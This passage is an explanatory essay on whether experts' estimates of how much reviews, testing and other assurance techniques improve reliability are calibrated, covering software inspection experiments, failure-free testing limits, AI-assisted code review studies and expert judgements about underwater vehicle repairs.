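# Are expert estimates of reliability gains from assurance techniques calibrated?

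## What experts estimate and how an estimate can be checked

Engineers use assurance techniques to find faults in a system or to justify trust in it. Engineers and safety assessors often express the effect of such work as a percentage. For example, a team leader might estimate that code review removes 70% of the bugs, or an assessor might write that a new safeguard cuts the risk of an accident by 90%. A stated gain is an expert's estimate of how much a technique or safeguard reduces defects, failures or risk. It may appear in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Stated probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the statements they are attached to prove true.

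Few studies directly test experts' estimates of how much a technique improves reliability. Such a test requires an estimate recorded in advance and a later count of failures with and without the technique. Most of the evidence concerns related judgements, such as how likely a finished system is to fail or whether one technique works better than another. It comes from software, underwater vehicles, aviation, nuclear power, spaceflight and, recently, AI, and it includes several kinds of numbers that need to be distinguished.

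### The techniques and the numbers

In a review, or inspection, people read a design or program and look for mistakes. Testing means running the system and comparing what it does with what it should do. In static analysis, a tool examines a program's text without running it, for instance to find a variable that the program reads before setting it. Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking the steps, that a program or design meets a written specification.

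These techniques do not all catch the same defects. Hatton (2001) pointed out in *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* that reviewers can find any fault in the text, including one that would never cause trouble in the system's lifetime, while testers find a fault only by making it cause a failure. A proof can cover every input at once, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warned in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the proof may contain an error and that the formal description may not match the real product and its surroundings. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) later complained in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

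An expert who puts a number on any of this could mean at least four things.

| Number | Example | What it takes to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection share | The review finds 60% of the defects present | A count of the defects that the review missed |
| Reduction in failure rate | The tests halved the failures per year | Failure records and hours of use, with the tests and without |
| Failure probability per demand | The shutdown system fails on 1 in 10,000 occasions when it has to act | A great many demands, real or simulated |
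| Confidence in a claim | The assessor is 95% sure that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 | Many such statements, and the fraction that proved true |

The share of defects detected is hard to calculate because nobody has a full list of the defects present. People most often leave out their confidence in an estimate. An assessor may be 99% sure that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 100 demands but only 60% sure that the same system fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini therefore treat the claim and the confidence in it as a pair, and they criticise standards that do not separate the two. IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related control systems, defines safety integrity levels (SILs), which are bands of permitted failure probability with prescribed development practices. Following good practice is evidence that the software may contain no faults, which differs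 from evidence that it fails less often than a stated bound. In 2011 the standard's users did not agree on what they could claim after following the practices for a given level. An assessor's view of a failure probability can also be summarised in more than one way, and the value that seems most likely can be far below the average over all the values that seem possible.

### Ten defects

Detection share and reduction in failure rate can differ greatly, although they sound like the same thing. For example, a program might have ten defects, one that causes a failure on 1 in 1,000 demands and nine that each cause a failure on 1 in 1,000,000. If no two defects cause a failure on the same demand, the program fails on 1,009 demands in a million.

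Reviewers who find and remove the nine rare defects have a detection share of 90%, but they lower the failure rate by only 0.9%, from 1,009 failures per million demands to 1,000. Reviewers who remove only the common defect have a detection share of 10% and eliminate 99.1% of the failures. An expert who promises "a 90% improvement" could therefore be exactly right about defects while overestimating the reduction in failures by a factor of about 100.

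The gain also depends on which defects the technique finds. If testers run 5,000 demands drawn at random from real use, they have a 99.3% chance of finding the common defect and a 0.5% chance of finding each rare one. They will find about one defect in ten, nearly always the common one, which causes nearly all the failures. Reviewers with a 60% chance of spotting any given defect, however often it causes failures, would remove 60% of the failures on average over many programs like this one. In any single program, though, they would remove nearly all of the failures or, four times in ten, almost none. An estimated gain of 60% would therefore match the average but be wrong for each program.

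Real defects do seem to be this unequal. The best-known evidence is a 1984 study by Ed Adams of IBM, *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, which used failure records from the company's customers. According to Hatton, around 2% of the faults caused most of the failures that users saw, and a third of the faults caused failures so rarely that in practice they never did. Littlewood and Strigini put the rate for that third at about one failure in 5,000 years of execution. How often such a fault appears in use depends on how many copies are running. A customer with one machine would never see it, but it would appear about once a year across 5,000 machines running round the clock.

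Adams, who was interested in maintenance, concluded that most of the benefit of fixing defects before they cause failures comes from a fairly small number of defects with high failure rates, which turn up early in a program's service. Later fixes may do little good and some harm. Hatton cites the study as finding that one correction in seven was itself faulty.

That example comes from one company's software decades ago, but a laboratory experiment shows the same pattern. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center by Butler and Finelli, uses data from an earlier experiment in which researchers removed bugs from a program one at a time and measured its failure rate after each repair. After two repairs, the program failed on 10.7% of inputs. The third repair reduced this to 0.26%, and the fourth to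 0.21%. The third repair therefore removed 98% of the remaining failures and the fourth removed 19%, although each fixed one bug.

Most fault records cannot provide this kind of evidence. Jones (2020) observed in *What do we know about software reliability?*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, that most fault data don't include how much the software was used. Adams had usage data because IBM charged customers by machine usage.

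### Accuracy, narrowness and calibration

*Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) uses a jar of 250 marbles to explain the qualities of an estimate. A guess of 240 is more accurate than a guess of 230 because it is closer to the truth. A range of 240 to 260 is what the paper calls more certain than a range of 200 to 300 because it is narrower. An estimator who gives 90% ranges is calibrated if the truth falls inside them 90% of the time, and overconfident if it falls inside less often.

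Suppose an engineer gives a 90% range for the number of defects that customers will report in each of twenty unrelated software releases. If the engineer is calibrated, about eighteen of the ranges should contain the true number. If only eleven do, a hit rate of 55%, the ranges are too narrow, though their midpoints may still be quite accurate. A calibrated engineer would do this badly by chance less than once in ten thousand attempts.

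Calibration alone is easy to achieve, however. The engineer could raise the hit rate by making every range very wide. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, a review of psychological research for people who assess computer systems, gives the example of a weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every day. That forecaster is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Scoring rules for experts therefore reward informative answers as well as honest ones.

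Showing that an expert is calibrated requires many predictions that events can contradict. Strigini describes an expert who has judged twenty products over a career, each as very unlikely to cause an accident in the next fifty years. None has caused one so far. That is reassuring, but it hardly validates the judgement, since twenty much more dangerous products might well have the same record.

### How far failure-free testing goes

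One way to avoid relying on judgement is to run the system and see. Suppose that a system fails on each demand with probability p. The chance that it gets through n demands without a failure is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To claim with confidence C that the failure probability is below p, testers need a run so long that a system as bad as p would have survived it with a probability of no more than 1 − C. Solving for the length of the run gives:

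n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that a program's probability of failure per demand is no higher than 1 in 1,000, testers need 2,995 demands without a failure. For 99% confidence they need 4,603. Lowering the target probability lengthens the test much more, since dividing it by ten multiplies the number of demands by about ten. A target of 1 in 1,000,000 at 95% confidence therefore takes about 3 million demands. If the program fails once during the test for 1 in 1,000 and the testers leave it unchanged, the 95% figure rises to about 4,740. If they repair it, they have a different program, possibly with a new fault, and a cautious assessor starts the count again.

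The formula assumes that the test demands resemble those of real use in kind and frequency, and that a person or program recognises every failure. It also assumes that the failure probability stays the same from one demand to the next and that no demand affects another. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt now concerned the test equipment and the means of deciding whether an output is correct.

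The 95% describes how a bad system would perform in the test, which is not quite the same as an assessor's confidence in the claim. An assessor who began by treating every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely would end up almost exactly 95% sure, but one who began with strong opinions would end up with a different level of confidence.

Running a few thousand simulated demands is practical for a shutdown system that rarely has to act, but flight controls would take far longer to test. Butler and Finelli calculated how long for a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which means a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. The expected wait for a single failure is 1,141,550 years with one copy on test, 114,155 years with ten copies, and 114 years with ten thousand.

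They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to use a reliability growth model, which extrapolates the repaired program's reliability from the failures seen during debugging. When fitted to the program in the bug-removal experiment, such a model implies that engineers must remove 23 bugs to meet the flight-control target, and that waiting for the last one to appear would take about 340,000 years.

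The other way to avoid the test is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, the calculated chance of a system failure in an hour (at one execution per second) is about 1 in 100 million. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would allow. To show that coincident failures are rare enough in a particular system, engineers would need to run the same impossible test that voting was meant to avoid.

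Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by a different argument. They showed that someone with no prior opinion, after watching a program run for some time without failure, should give it a 50:50 chance of running for as long again without failing. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires either a billion hours of failure-free testing or strong prior beliefs from another source. In their example, an observer who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours after testing for only a thousand must more or less believe before the test that the program will run for a million.

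Littlewood and Strigini come closest to stating gains when they consider whether those beliefs could come from the quality of the development method. If a method has produced n systems and all n met their target, a person who started with no opinion should give the next system a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting it too. After ten successes in ten projects, that is 11/12, or about 92%, assuming the new project resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini also remarked that software engineering has many strong claims for particular methods but little evidence for them.

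Later writers have said that the 1993 paper sets a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can justify, often a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 per demand. Its authors rejected this reading in 2011. They said the limit depends on the system and the evidence available for it, and that a few lines of code in a reactor protection system are not comparable with air traffic control.

### Where expertise should help

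Where testing cannot show that a system meets its reliability target, assessors rely on judgement. Rae and Alexander identified three possible reasons why an expert's estimate of risk might be better than anyone else's. The expert may have private information, such as failure records that outsiders have not seen. They may have domain knowledge, meaning they understand causes well enough to predict how a structure will behave under a load it has never carried. Or they may be good at forecasting in any subject.

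Private information and forecasting skill both depend on past events that resemble future ones, and major accidents are too rare to provide them. Domain knowledge can apply to new situations as long as the causes are understood. Rae and Alexander therefore think expert judgement plausibly deserves special standing, but only for well understood local causes. The advantage should be greatest when a few physical laws from a single field determine the outcome, and smallest when nobody is sure what the model should include. They contrast predicting how a given rate of carbon dioxide emissions will change global temperature with predicting how governments will react.

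Some of the evidence Rae and Alexander cite suggests that experts have little advantage over lay people even in their own field. Insurance underwriters did only slightly better than lay people on questions about mortality like those they dealt with at work. When nobody knew the answer until after the estimate, experts were no more accurate than lay people but still gave narrower ranges. Rae and Alexander attribute much of this to missing feedback, since people do not get better at a task when they never find out how they did.

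They go rather too far, though, when they say, citing an earlier author, that the failure rates in standards such as IEC 61508 are too low for anyone ever to demonstrate, even at SIL 1, the least demanding level. This is nearly right for equipment that works continuously. SIL 1 begins there at one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and a single copy would have to run for about 34 years without such a failure to give 95% confidence in that rate. For equipment that acts only on demand, SIL 1 covers failure probabilities between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and 299 demands without a failure would give 95% confidence in even the stricter figure. Assessors of on-demand equipment at SIL 1 could therefore get feedback on their estimates if somebody arranged it.

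Strigini had made a similar case two decades earlier, arguing that to become an expert judge of reliability, a person needs a large and fair sample of similar problems, the correct answers to them, and evidence that bears on those answers. An engineer who says that a product will fail less than once in a billion hours should therefore have seen several similar products reach that figure, and nobody has. Strigini concluded that an expert who predicts that a system will miss such a target is easier to believe than one who predicts success, since the pessimist may well have seen projects fail. The same conditions explain why weather forecasters are well calibrated. They forecast often and learn the results soon, and their scores count towards pay and promotion. Doctors were badly calibrated in the studies that Strigini reviewed.

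Strigini warned that these sources lean towards the pessimistic side of the psychological literature and that most of the experiments used lay people. In one exception, in 1976, Hynes and Vanmarcke asked expert engineers how high builders could raise an embankment before it collapsed. The predictions fell into two clusters, and the embankment collapsed at a height between them, outside the 95% limits of both groups. Soil mechanics is a very local physical cause, so this result is hard to reconcile with Rae and Alexander's optimism about such causes. The experiment tested a physical prediction rather than a stated gain, but it suggests that understanding a mechanism is not enough for an engineer to judge how wide a range should be.

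Strigini also suggested asking experts easier questions. A specialist who cannot defend a failure probability may still be able to argue rigorously that one system is more reliable than another. This might also help with stated gains, which are comparisons too. However, the same review reports an experiment by Basili and Green in which software engineers consistently believed they found more bugs by testing than by inspection, although the logs of their own work recorded more found by inspection.

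## Reviewers and testers judging how many defects they found

Basili and Green's engineers could have checked their belief against their own logs, but people estimating what fraction of all the defects a review caught usually have no record of the total. Researchers can create one by planting defects in a program, then comparing the share reviewers think they found with the share they actually found.

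### Thirty engineers at Bosch Telecom

El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999), in *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, report such an experiment with thirty professional developers at the German equipment maker Bosch Telecom. The developers took part in three groups of ten. Formal inspection was new to them, so they received some training first. Each then worked alone, inspecting a C module from the company's running systems with a one-page checklist of 27 questions on topics such as memory, comparisons and control flow.

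The three modules had between 375 and 666 lines. Beforehand, the module's author or another very experienced developer had inserted defects that testing usually reveals but no compiler would flag, taking care to reuse defects that people had really made. When a participant reported a genuine defect that was not on the list, the researchers added it and rescored the other participants. The final lists had 10, 8 and 11 defects. After the reading, each engineer estimated what percentage of the module's defects they had found.

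That percentage is the share of defects detected, so the experiment comes close to directly testing an estimate of reliability gain. However, the engineers were judging a review they had just finished, not predicting how a future one would go. They also estimated defects rather than failures, and a few defects can cause most of the failures.

An engineer who finds 15 defects and believes they are 75% of the total implies that there were 15 / 0.75 = 20 defects, so 5 remain. El Emam and colleagues compared each engineer's implied total with the true one. The median error was zero, but a quarter of the engineers put the total at least 25% too low, and another quarter put it at least 21% too high.

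A median error of zero means that overestimates and underestimates were equally common, so a typical engineer could still be wrong. Suppose three engineers each find six of a module's ten defects, a true share of 60%. The first estimates 60%. The second estimates 80%, which implies 7.5 defects in all and matches the lower quartile of the Bosch errors. The third estimates 50%, which implies 12 defects and is about as far off as the upper quartile. The median of the three estimates is correct, but a manager who asked only the second engineer would expect one or two more defects when there are four.

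The percentage error is therefore much larger for the remaining defects than for the total. The second engineer underestimates the total by 25% but the remaining defects by 62.5%, because the six defects already found are in both the estimated and the actual total, so the whole error is in the number remaining. Managers usually want to know how many defects remain.

One engineer, who normally worked on a different platform, estimated having found a very small share of the defects, which implied a total that was far too high. Such overestimates of the total have no upper limit. For example, someone who finds six of eight defects but estimates 25% implies a total of 24. Underestimates are limited because nobody can claim to have found more than 100%, so the implied total is never below the number found.

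Neither experience with C nor experience with the application made a detectable difference. This is weak evidence that experience doesn't matter, because most of the engineers rated themselves as experienced. Also, with only thirty people, a correlation below about 0.3 would not have been significant.

The engineers gave single numbers rather than ranges, so the experiment can't show whether they knew how uncertain they were. An engineer who had claimed to be within 20% of the true total would have been correct at most about half the time.

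El Emam and colleagues recommend using such estimates to decide whether a document needs a second inspection. They found that decisions based on the estimates were almost never worse than the company's usual practice, which was to reinspect hardly anything, and were much better when the quality target was strict. But the usual practice is easy to beat under a strict target, because nearly every module then needs a second inspection, and always reinspecting would have beaten it too. The estimates also had no consequences for the people who made them, and the researchers warn that a team behind schedule may be tempted to exaggerate the share of defects it found to get a document passed.

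### What the averages are worth

An engineer who had no idea how a review went could quote the average for reviews in general, but the published averages disagree. El Emam and colleagues cite a literature review in which inspections of code and design documents found 57% of the defects on average. *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) reports a mean of 34% and a median of 30% for inspections, with results ranging from 8.5% to 92.7%. Wagner weighted every published result equally because many publications did not give a sample size, so neither the mean nor the median is very reliable. An expert's estimate that reviews find 60% of defects would be close to the first survey's average but nearly twice Wagner's mean.

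Testing does a little better in Wagner's survey, finding 50% of defects on average, with a range from 7% to 89%. The survey found very little evidence on static analysis. In one evaluation, three tools for Java found 81% of the known defects after the researchers had discarded the false warnings, which made up about two thirds of all warnings on average. But the tools found only 22% of the most severe defects and 20% of the next most severe, so the 81% figure would greatly overstate their gain on the defects that matter most.

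The mix of defects also affects the share that reviewers find. In an experiment by Basili and Selby that Wagner cites, people reading code missed 29% of computation defects but 79% of data-handling defects. A share measured on one program may therefore not apply to a program with a different mix of defects.

### Checking an estimate with a second reader

Capture-recapture estimates the number of defects with a calculation instead of relying on the reviewer's feeling. Biologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking and releasing the animals they catch, then checking how many in a second catch are marked. In software, two people review the same document separately and then compare their lists of defects.

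Suppose that the first reviewer finds 12 defects, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's defects. If that reviewer found half of everything, then 10 defects are half of the total, which must be 20. In general:

estimated total = (found by first × found by second) / found by both

Together the reviewers have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different defects, so an estimated 4 remain. The first reviewer found 12 of the estimated 20, or 60%, and we can compare this with the share that the reviewer claimed.

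The calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all defects are equally easy to find, but real defects vary in difficulty. Suppose a program has 10 easy defects, which each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, for which the chance is 15%. On average, each reviewer reports 12 defects, and 8 or 9 of these are on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 17 instead of 30. The reviewers would conclude that one or two defects remained when there were about 15, because they had both found most of the easy defects and missed many of the same hard ones. If the reviewers specialise in different kinds of defect, their lists overlap less and the estimate comes out too high.

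*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested six versions of capture-recapture on reviews by software professionals at NASA. The professionals had read requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects, and the researchers combined their results into simulated teams of different sizes. The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four reviewers, no version was accurate enough to use. The best one for three reviewers had a median error of −27%. With four or more reviewers, the most accurate versions were those that allow for some defects being harder to find than others.

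On these figures, asking one Bosch engineer looks better than applying a formula to three NASA reviewers' findings, but the documents and people were different, and El Emam and colleagues didn't compare the two methods on the same reviews. Researchers at Bell Labs once asked inspectors whether capture-recapture estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors thought they did. This offers limited reassurance, because defects that nobody noticed would be missing from both the calculation and the inspectors' impressions.

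### Judging which technique worked best

The Bosch researchers took up the idea because of R. W. Selby's 1985 doctoral thesis, which compared code reading with two kinds of testing. Selby asked people to estimate the percentage of faults they had found. The correlation between the estimated and actual percentages was 0.57 overall and 0.79 for code readers.

These correlations are fairly high, but they measure whether people who did better also gave higher estimates, not whether the estimates were right. If everyone claimed exactly twice the share they had found, the correlation would still be 1.

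Students in Madrid did worse on a related question: which of three techniques had found the most defects? In *On (Mis)Perceptions of Testing Effectiveness*, Vegas, Riofrío and colleagues (2024) taught final-year computer science students code reading, branch testing and equivalence partitioning. In branch testing, the tester tries to make the program take each path at every decision. In equivalence partitioning, the tester divides the possible inputs into classes that the program should treat alike and tries examples from each class. Each student used each technique once, on a different small C program with six or seven planted faults, before answering.

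They ran the experiment twice, with 32 students and then with 46, although not all of them answered the question. The loss from a wrong answer is the share of faults the student found with their best technique minus the share they found with the one they named. Cohen's kappa measures how well the answers agree with the results, and is 0 when students do no better than chance and 1 when they are always right.

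| | First run | Second run | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 23 | 37 | 60 |
| Students who named the wrong technique | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Kappa (95% interval) | 0.245 (−0.072 to 0.557) | 0.193 (−0.023 to 0.430) | 0.241 (0.059 to 0.444) |
| Mean cost of a wrong answer (percentage points) | 31 | 25 | 27 |
| Median cost (percentage points) | 26 | 17 | 17 |

Half of the students correctly named the technique that had worked best for them. Random guesses that named each technique as often as the students did would have been right a little over a third of the time, so the students did only somewhat better than chance. One student named branch testing, although the share of faults they found with it was 86 percentage points lower than with another technique.

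Most of the mistakes were much smaller than that. In the second run, 13 of the 19 wrong answers came from students who picked a technique that found one fault fewer than their best one. With six planted faults, that is a difference of about 17 percentage points.

### Why the engineers did better than the students

The results may differ partly because professionals judge their own work better than students do. But experience had no visible effect at Bosch, and the software engineers in Basili and Green's study also got a ranking wrong. A study that gave both tasks to both professionals and students would settle the matter, but nobody seems to have done one.

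The form of the question probably matters more. A median can be exactly right while half of the individual answers are far off, but every individual error counts in a ranking. Errors as large as those at Bosch could produce many wrong rankings. For example, someone might find 67% of the faults with one technique and 50% with another. An error at the upper quartile would lower their estimate for the first technique to 55%, and an error at the lower quartile would raise their estimate for the second to 67%, reversing the order. If errors of this size were independent and followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, this person would get the order wrong about 28% of the time, even with only two techniques to compare. (An optimist would probably overrate both, which would help keep them in order.) The two experiments therefore conflict less than they seem to.

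The Bosch engineers also answered right after one reading, with their own lists of defects to refer to, while the students answered after three weekly sessions. In the first run, the students used tests supplied by the researchers instead of the ones they had designed, so they never saw how well their own tests worked. In the second run they used their own tests, but agreement was no better.

In both Selby's thesis and the Madrid experiments, people judged code reading more accurately than the other techniques. Over both Madrid runs, Vegas and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.420 for code reading, 0.116 for branch testing and 0.168 for equivalence partitioning. They first thought this was because readers could remember the faults they had identified, while testers had only written tests. But in the second run, students ran their own tests and still judged code reading most accurately, which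 counts against that explanation.

In the second run, the researchers also asked in which program the students had found the most defects. Each student had used each technique on a different program, so anyone who knew which technique had worked best should also have known the program. But kappa for the programs was 0.401, about twice the figure for the techniques, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Perhaps the students remembered roughly how each session had gone but let other opinions influence their answers about techniques. The technique they called most effective was often the one they believed they had applied best (kappa 0.561). Their favourite technique was a poor guide to which had worked best, since 26 of the 38 students preferred equivalence partitioning but only 9 of those 26 had done best with it.

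Both experiments used planted defects, so planting can't explain the difference, but it does make either result harder to apply to ordinary work. Some specialists in software reliability have argued that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. The Bosch modules came from real systems, so they may also have contained unlisted defects that no participant noticed. If a module with 10 known defects had 3 more, an engineer whose estimate implied a total of 10 would have scored as perfect but been 23% too low. Participants in a training exercise can also guess how many defects an organiser is likely to plant, a hint that reviewers of new code don't have.

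### Beliefs about what makes software reliable

Experts who estimate a gain before work begins have to rely on general beliefs about what works. Researchers have compared some beliefs about the causes and signs of bugs with project records. These beliefs are not estimates of gains, but an expert might well base an estimate on them.

Shrikanth and Menzies (2019), in *Assessing Developer Beliefs*, took eight beliefs from a survey of 395 practitioners and checked them against 46 software projects. Most practitioners (64%) correctly believed that files changed by more developers have more bugs. A smaller majority (52%) thought that recently created files tend to be buggy, but the correlation in the records was close to zero. The strongest correlation was with the number of times developers had changed a file, which only 46% had chosen. This last comparison is a bit unfair to the practitioners,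 because Shrikanth and Menzies measured bugs by counting the changes that fixed them. Each fix also counts as a change, so some correlation was inevitable.

*Test case quality* (Lucrédio, Vincenzi and colleagues, 2023) examined eight common beliefs about good tests, for example that a test should be short, readable and limited to one aspect of a requirement. It found weak support for only one of them in 42 well-known open-source projects. However, the study counted how often developers had changed a test while fixing a bug, so it missed mistakes that tests caught before anyone saved them to the shared code. The result gives some reason to doubt the beliefs but doesn't refute them.

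### Security reviews and code written by AI

In security, a reviewer's instructions can matter more than the choice of technique. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) reports that OWASP, a software security non-profit, considers secure code review probably the most effective way to find security bugs early in development. It also describes an experiment in which developers often missed a well-known, easily detected vulnerability, though many of those who missed it could find it once they knew the code contained a vulnerability.

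In *Less is More*, Braz and Aeberhard (2022) ran an experiment with 150 participants, most with at least three years of professional experience. Asking them to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when the researchers had tailored it to the code. These results concern detection, not the reviewers' confidence. But an expert who estimates what share of defects code review detects, without saying what the reviewers were looking for, could be wrong by a large factor.

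Newer experiments have measured confidence when AI does some of the work. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), reviewers rated their confidence in their finished review from 1 to 5. The average was 3.5 for those who worked without help, 3.7 for those who started from an automatically generated review, and 3.8 for those whose starting review already identified several serious problems. The differences were not statistically significant.

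Practitioners seem aware of the difficulty. In design workshops with 17 practitioners on reviewing large AI-written changes, *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) found that the main obstacle was knowing how far to trust the code. Of 43 software professionals who then looked at a prototype tool, 63% expected it to reduce review effort. Nobody has yet compared that expectation with a measured reduction.

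The most detailed evidence on confidence comes from *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026). An assertion is a line of code that checks whether something is true, such as whether a function's output is a sorted list. In the study, 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, saw short functions with assertions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are older OpenAI models. Half of the assertions were wrong because they would reject some correct outputs.

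The programmers correctly judged 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they had judged it correctly. They took an average of 97 seconds to accept an incorrect assertion and 123 seconds to catch one. Experience with programming, Python or assertions did not predict who would do better.

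Plain-English comments didn't help overall. When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, accuracy was lower than with an exact comment, and confidence was higher than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99).

On these figures, if 10 in every 100 assertions were wrong, the programmers would approve about 5 of the wrong ones and 67 of the 90 correct ones. The error rate among approved assertions would be about 7% instead of 10%, a reduction of about 29%, and 23 correct assertions would be sent back. A confidence rating of 4 out of 5 is not a probability, but a manager who took it to mean that review removed 80% of the errors would overestimate the gain almost threefold.

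## Engineers judging whether repairs to underwater vehicles would hold

Finding a fault makes a system more reliable only if someone repairs it successfully. Before an underwater vehicle was sent to the Arctic, a group of experts estimated the probability that each planned repair would succeed, and later missions showed which faults came back. Comparing the estimates with those results comes close to a direct test of estimated reliability gains, although it covers single repairs rather than the reliability of the whole vehicle.

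### The vehicle and the experts

Canada wanted measurements of the Arctic seabed to support a claim to an extended continental shelf. A Canadian team built two ISE Explorers to take them, according to the University of Southampton's *The economic and geopolitical impact of improved risk management*. These autonomous underwater vehicles follow a planned route with no physical connection to a ship. They had to spend up to 72 hours under thick ice, where a critical failure would almost certainly have meant losing the vehicle.

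Trials in safer water had revealed 54 faults in the vehicle. In January 2010, five of its most experienced developers and users met in Halifax, Canada, to assess them. For each fault, they agreed on how likely it was to cause the loss of the vehicle, and then on a single probability that the planned repair, which could be a correction or a redesign, would eliminate it. An earlier study of another vehicle, *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments* (Brito, Griffiths and Challenor, 2010), had not included estimates of repair success.

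The risk calculation combines the two judgements:

risk from a fault after repair = risk before repair × (1 − probability that the repair works)

For example, if a fault has a 10% chance of causing a loss and its repair has a 90% chance of working, the remaining risk is 1%. *A Behavioral probabilistic risk assessment framework for managing autonomous underwater vehicle deployments* (Brito, Griffiths and colleagues, 2012) applied this calculation to six missions under the ice. The repairs reduced the calculated probability of losing the vehicle by 24% on a 336 km mission and by 11% to 16% on the other five.

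The 24% reduction in risk was calculated from the experts' own estimates, so it can't confirm them. The reduction in risk from the Space Shuttle redesigns was also calculated rather than observed. Brito and colleagues also report that the predicted and actual risks differed by at most 9%. But the vehicle's manufacturer described the missions as 100% successful, so the "actual" risk cannot be a count of lost vehicles. It presumably depends on the experts' later judgements about the faults that occurred, which would make the agreement less impressive.

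### Which faults came back

*Predicting the Validity of Expert Judgments* (Brito and Dawson, 2020) compared the estimates with 20 later missions by the two vehicles. Almost the same panel met again in July 2011 and answered eight questions about each repair, including whether anyone had implemented it, how much effort it had taken and whether it had proved robust in the field.

The published data cover 45 of the faults, and five of those 45 returned. The third column below shows how many repairs would be expected to fail if the stated probabilities were right.

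| Stated probability that the repair would work | Faults | Expected failed repairs | Faults that returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% to 100% | 29 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 40% to 60% | 12 | 6.0 | 3 |
| 0% to 10% | 4 | 3.9 | 2 |
| All | 45 | 12.6 | 5 |

The experts were good at telling safer repairs from doubtful ones. When a fault that returned is compared with one that didn't, the experts had given the returning fault's repair the lower chance of working about 89% of the time, counting ties as half. They also look too pessimistic, since they gave the repairs an average 72% chance of working and 89% of the faults did not return.

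However, according to the panel's later answers, eight faults received a different repair from the one the experts had judged, and five received no repair. Three of the five unrepaired faults returned, but that isn't evidence of how well the experts judge repairs. The other 32 faults received the repair the experts had in mind. The experts gave these repairs, on average, a 77% chance of holding, so about seven should have failed, but only two faults returned.

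Even this doesn't show that the experts were too pessimistic, because a fault can fail to recur by chance. Two of the five unrepaired faults never recurred. A fault that occurs on 5% of missions has a 36% chance of not occurring in 20 missions, and one that occurs on 1% of missions has an 82% chance.

Three of the five unrepaired faults reappeared. If faults reappear at the same rate after a failed repair, the two repaired faults that reappeared suggest about three failed repairs, fewer than the seven the experts expected. But five faults is a tiny sample, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. At 15%, two reappearing faults would suggest 13 or 14 failed repairs, about twice as many as the experts expected. We therefore cannot tell from these data whether the experts were too optimistic or too pessimistic.

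Brito and Dawson nevertheless describe the experts as overconfident. They cite a 2018 paper by Brito and Griffiths as showing that experts overestimate the chance that a repair will work. The raw counts for these 45 faults don't show overconfidence, and any conclusion that they do depends on assumptions about how often failed repairs go unnoticed.

### A repair judged adequate and a fault that stays away

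The panel's later verdicts on the repairs often do not match the mission records. The experts had given the repair of fault 46 a 50% chance of working. At the second workshop, the panel gave that repair full marks for robustness in the field, although the fault had returned twice according to the fault list and three times according to the mission list. The panel also gave the repairs of faults 11 and 19 no marks for robustness, yet neither fault reappeared.

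Engineers carried out 32 repairs as planned. The panel judged 29 of them robust or mostly robust, and 30 of the faults did not recur. Only the repair for fault 54 failed by both measures, so using the panel's verdicts instead of the mission records would give a similar success rate but a different set of failed repairs.

Someone also has to judge whether a new failure is an old fault returning. Faults 42 and 44 returned on the same three missions, and each time both have the same new fault number in the mission list. They look like one problem counted twice, in which case only four separate problems returned.

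### Adding effort to the prediction

To find out what else would help predict whether a fault returned, Brito and Dawson first tried a model with eight predictors, including whether engineers understood the fault and whether they had implemented the planned repair. The model didn't work well. Several predictors overlapped, and the stated probability had a large negative coefficient, which would mean that the repairs experts trusted most were the most likely to fail.

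Their final model uses only the stated probability and the effort put into the repair. It is a logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds that a fault stays away on a given mission:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 6.67 × stated probability + 0.865 × effort

Here p is the probability that the fault does not appear on that mission. The full model also has a random term for each fault, which is zero on average.

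For fault 46, the stated probability was 0.5 and the effort was 2. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The stated probability contributes 6.67 × 0.5 = 3.335.
2. The effort contributes 0.865 × 2 = 1.73.
3. The sum is 5.065, which means odds of about 158 to 1 and a 99.4% chance that the fault stays away on one mission.
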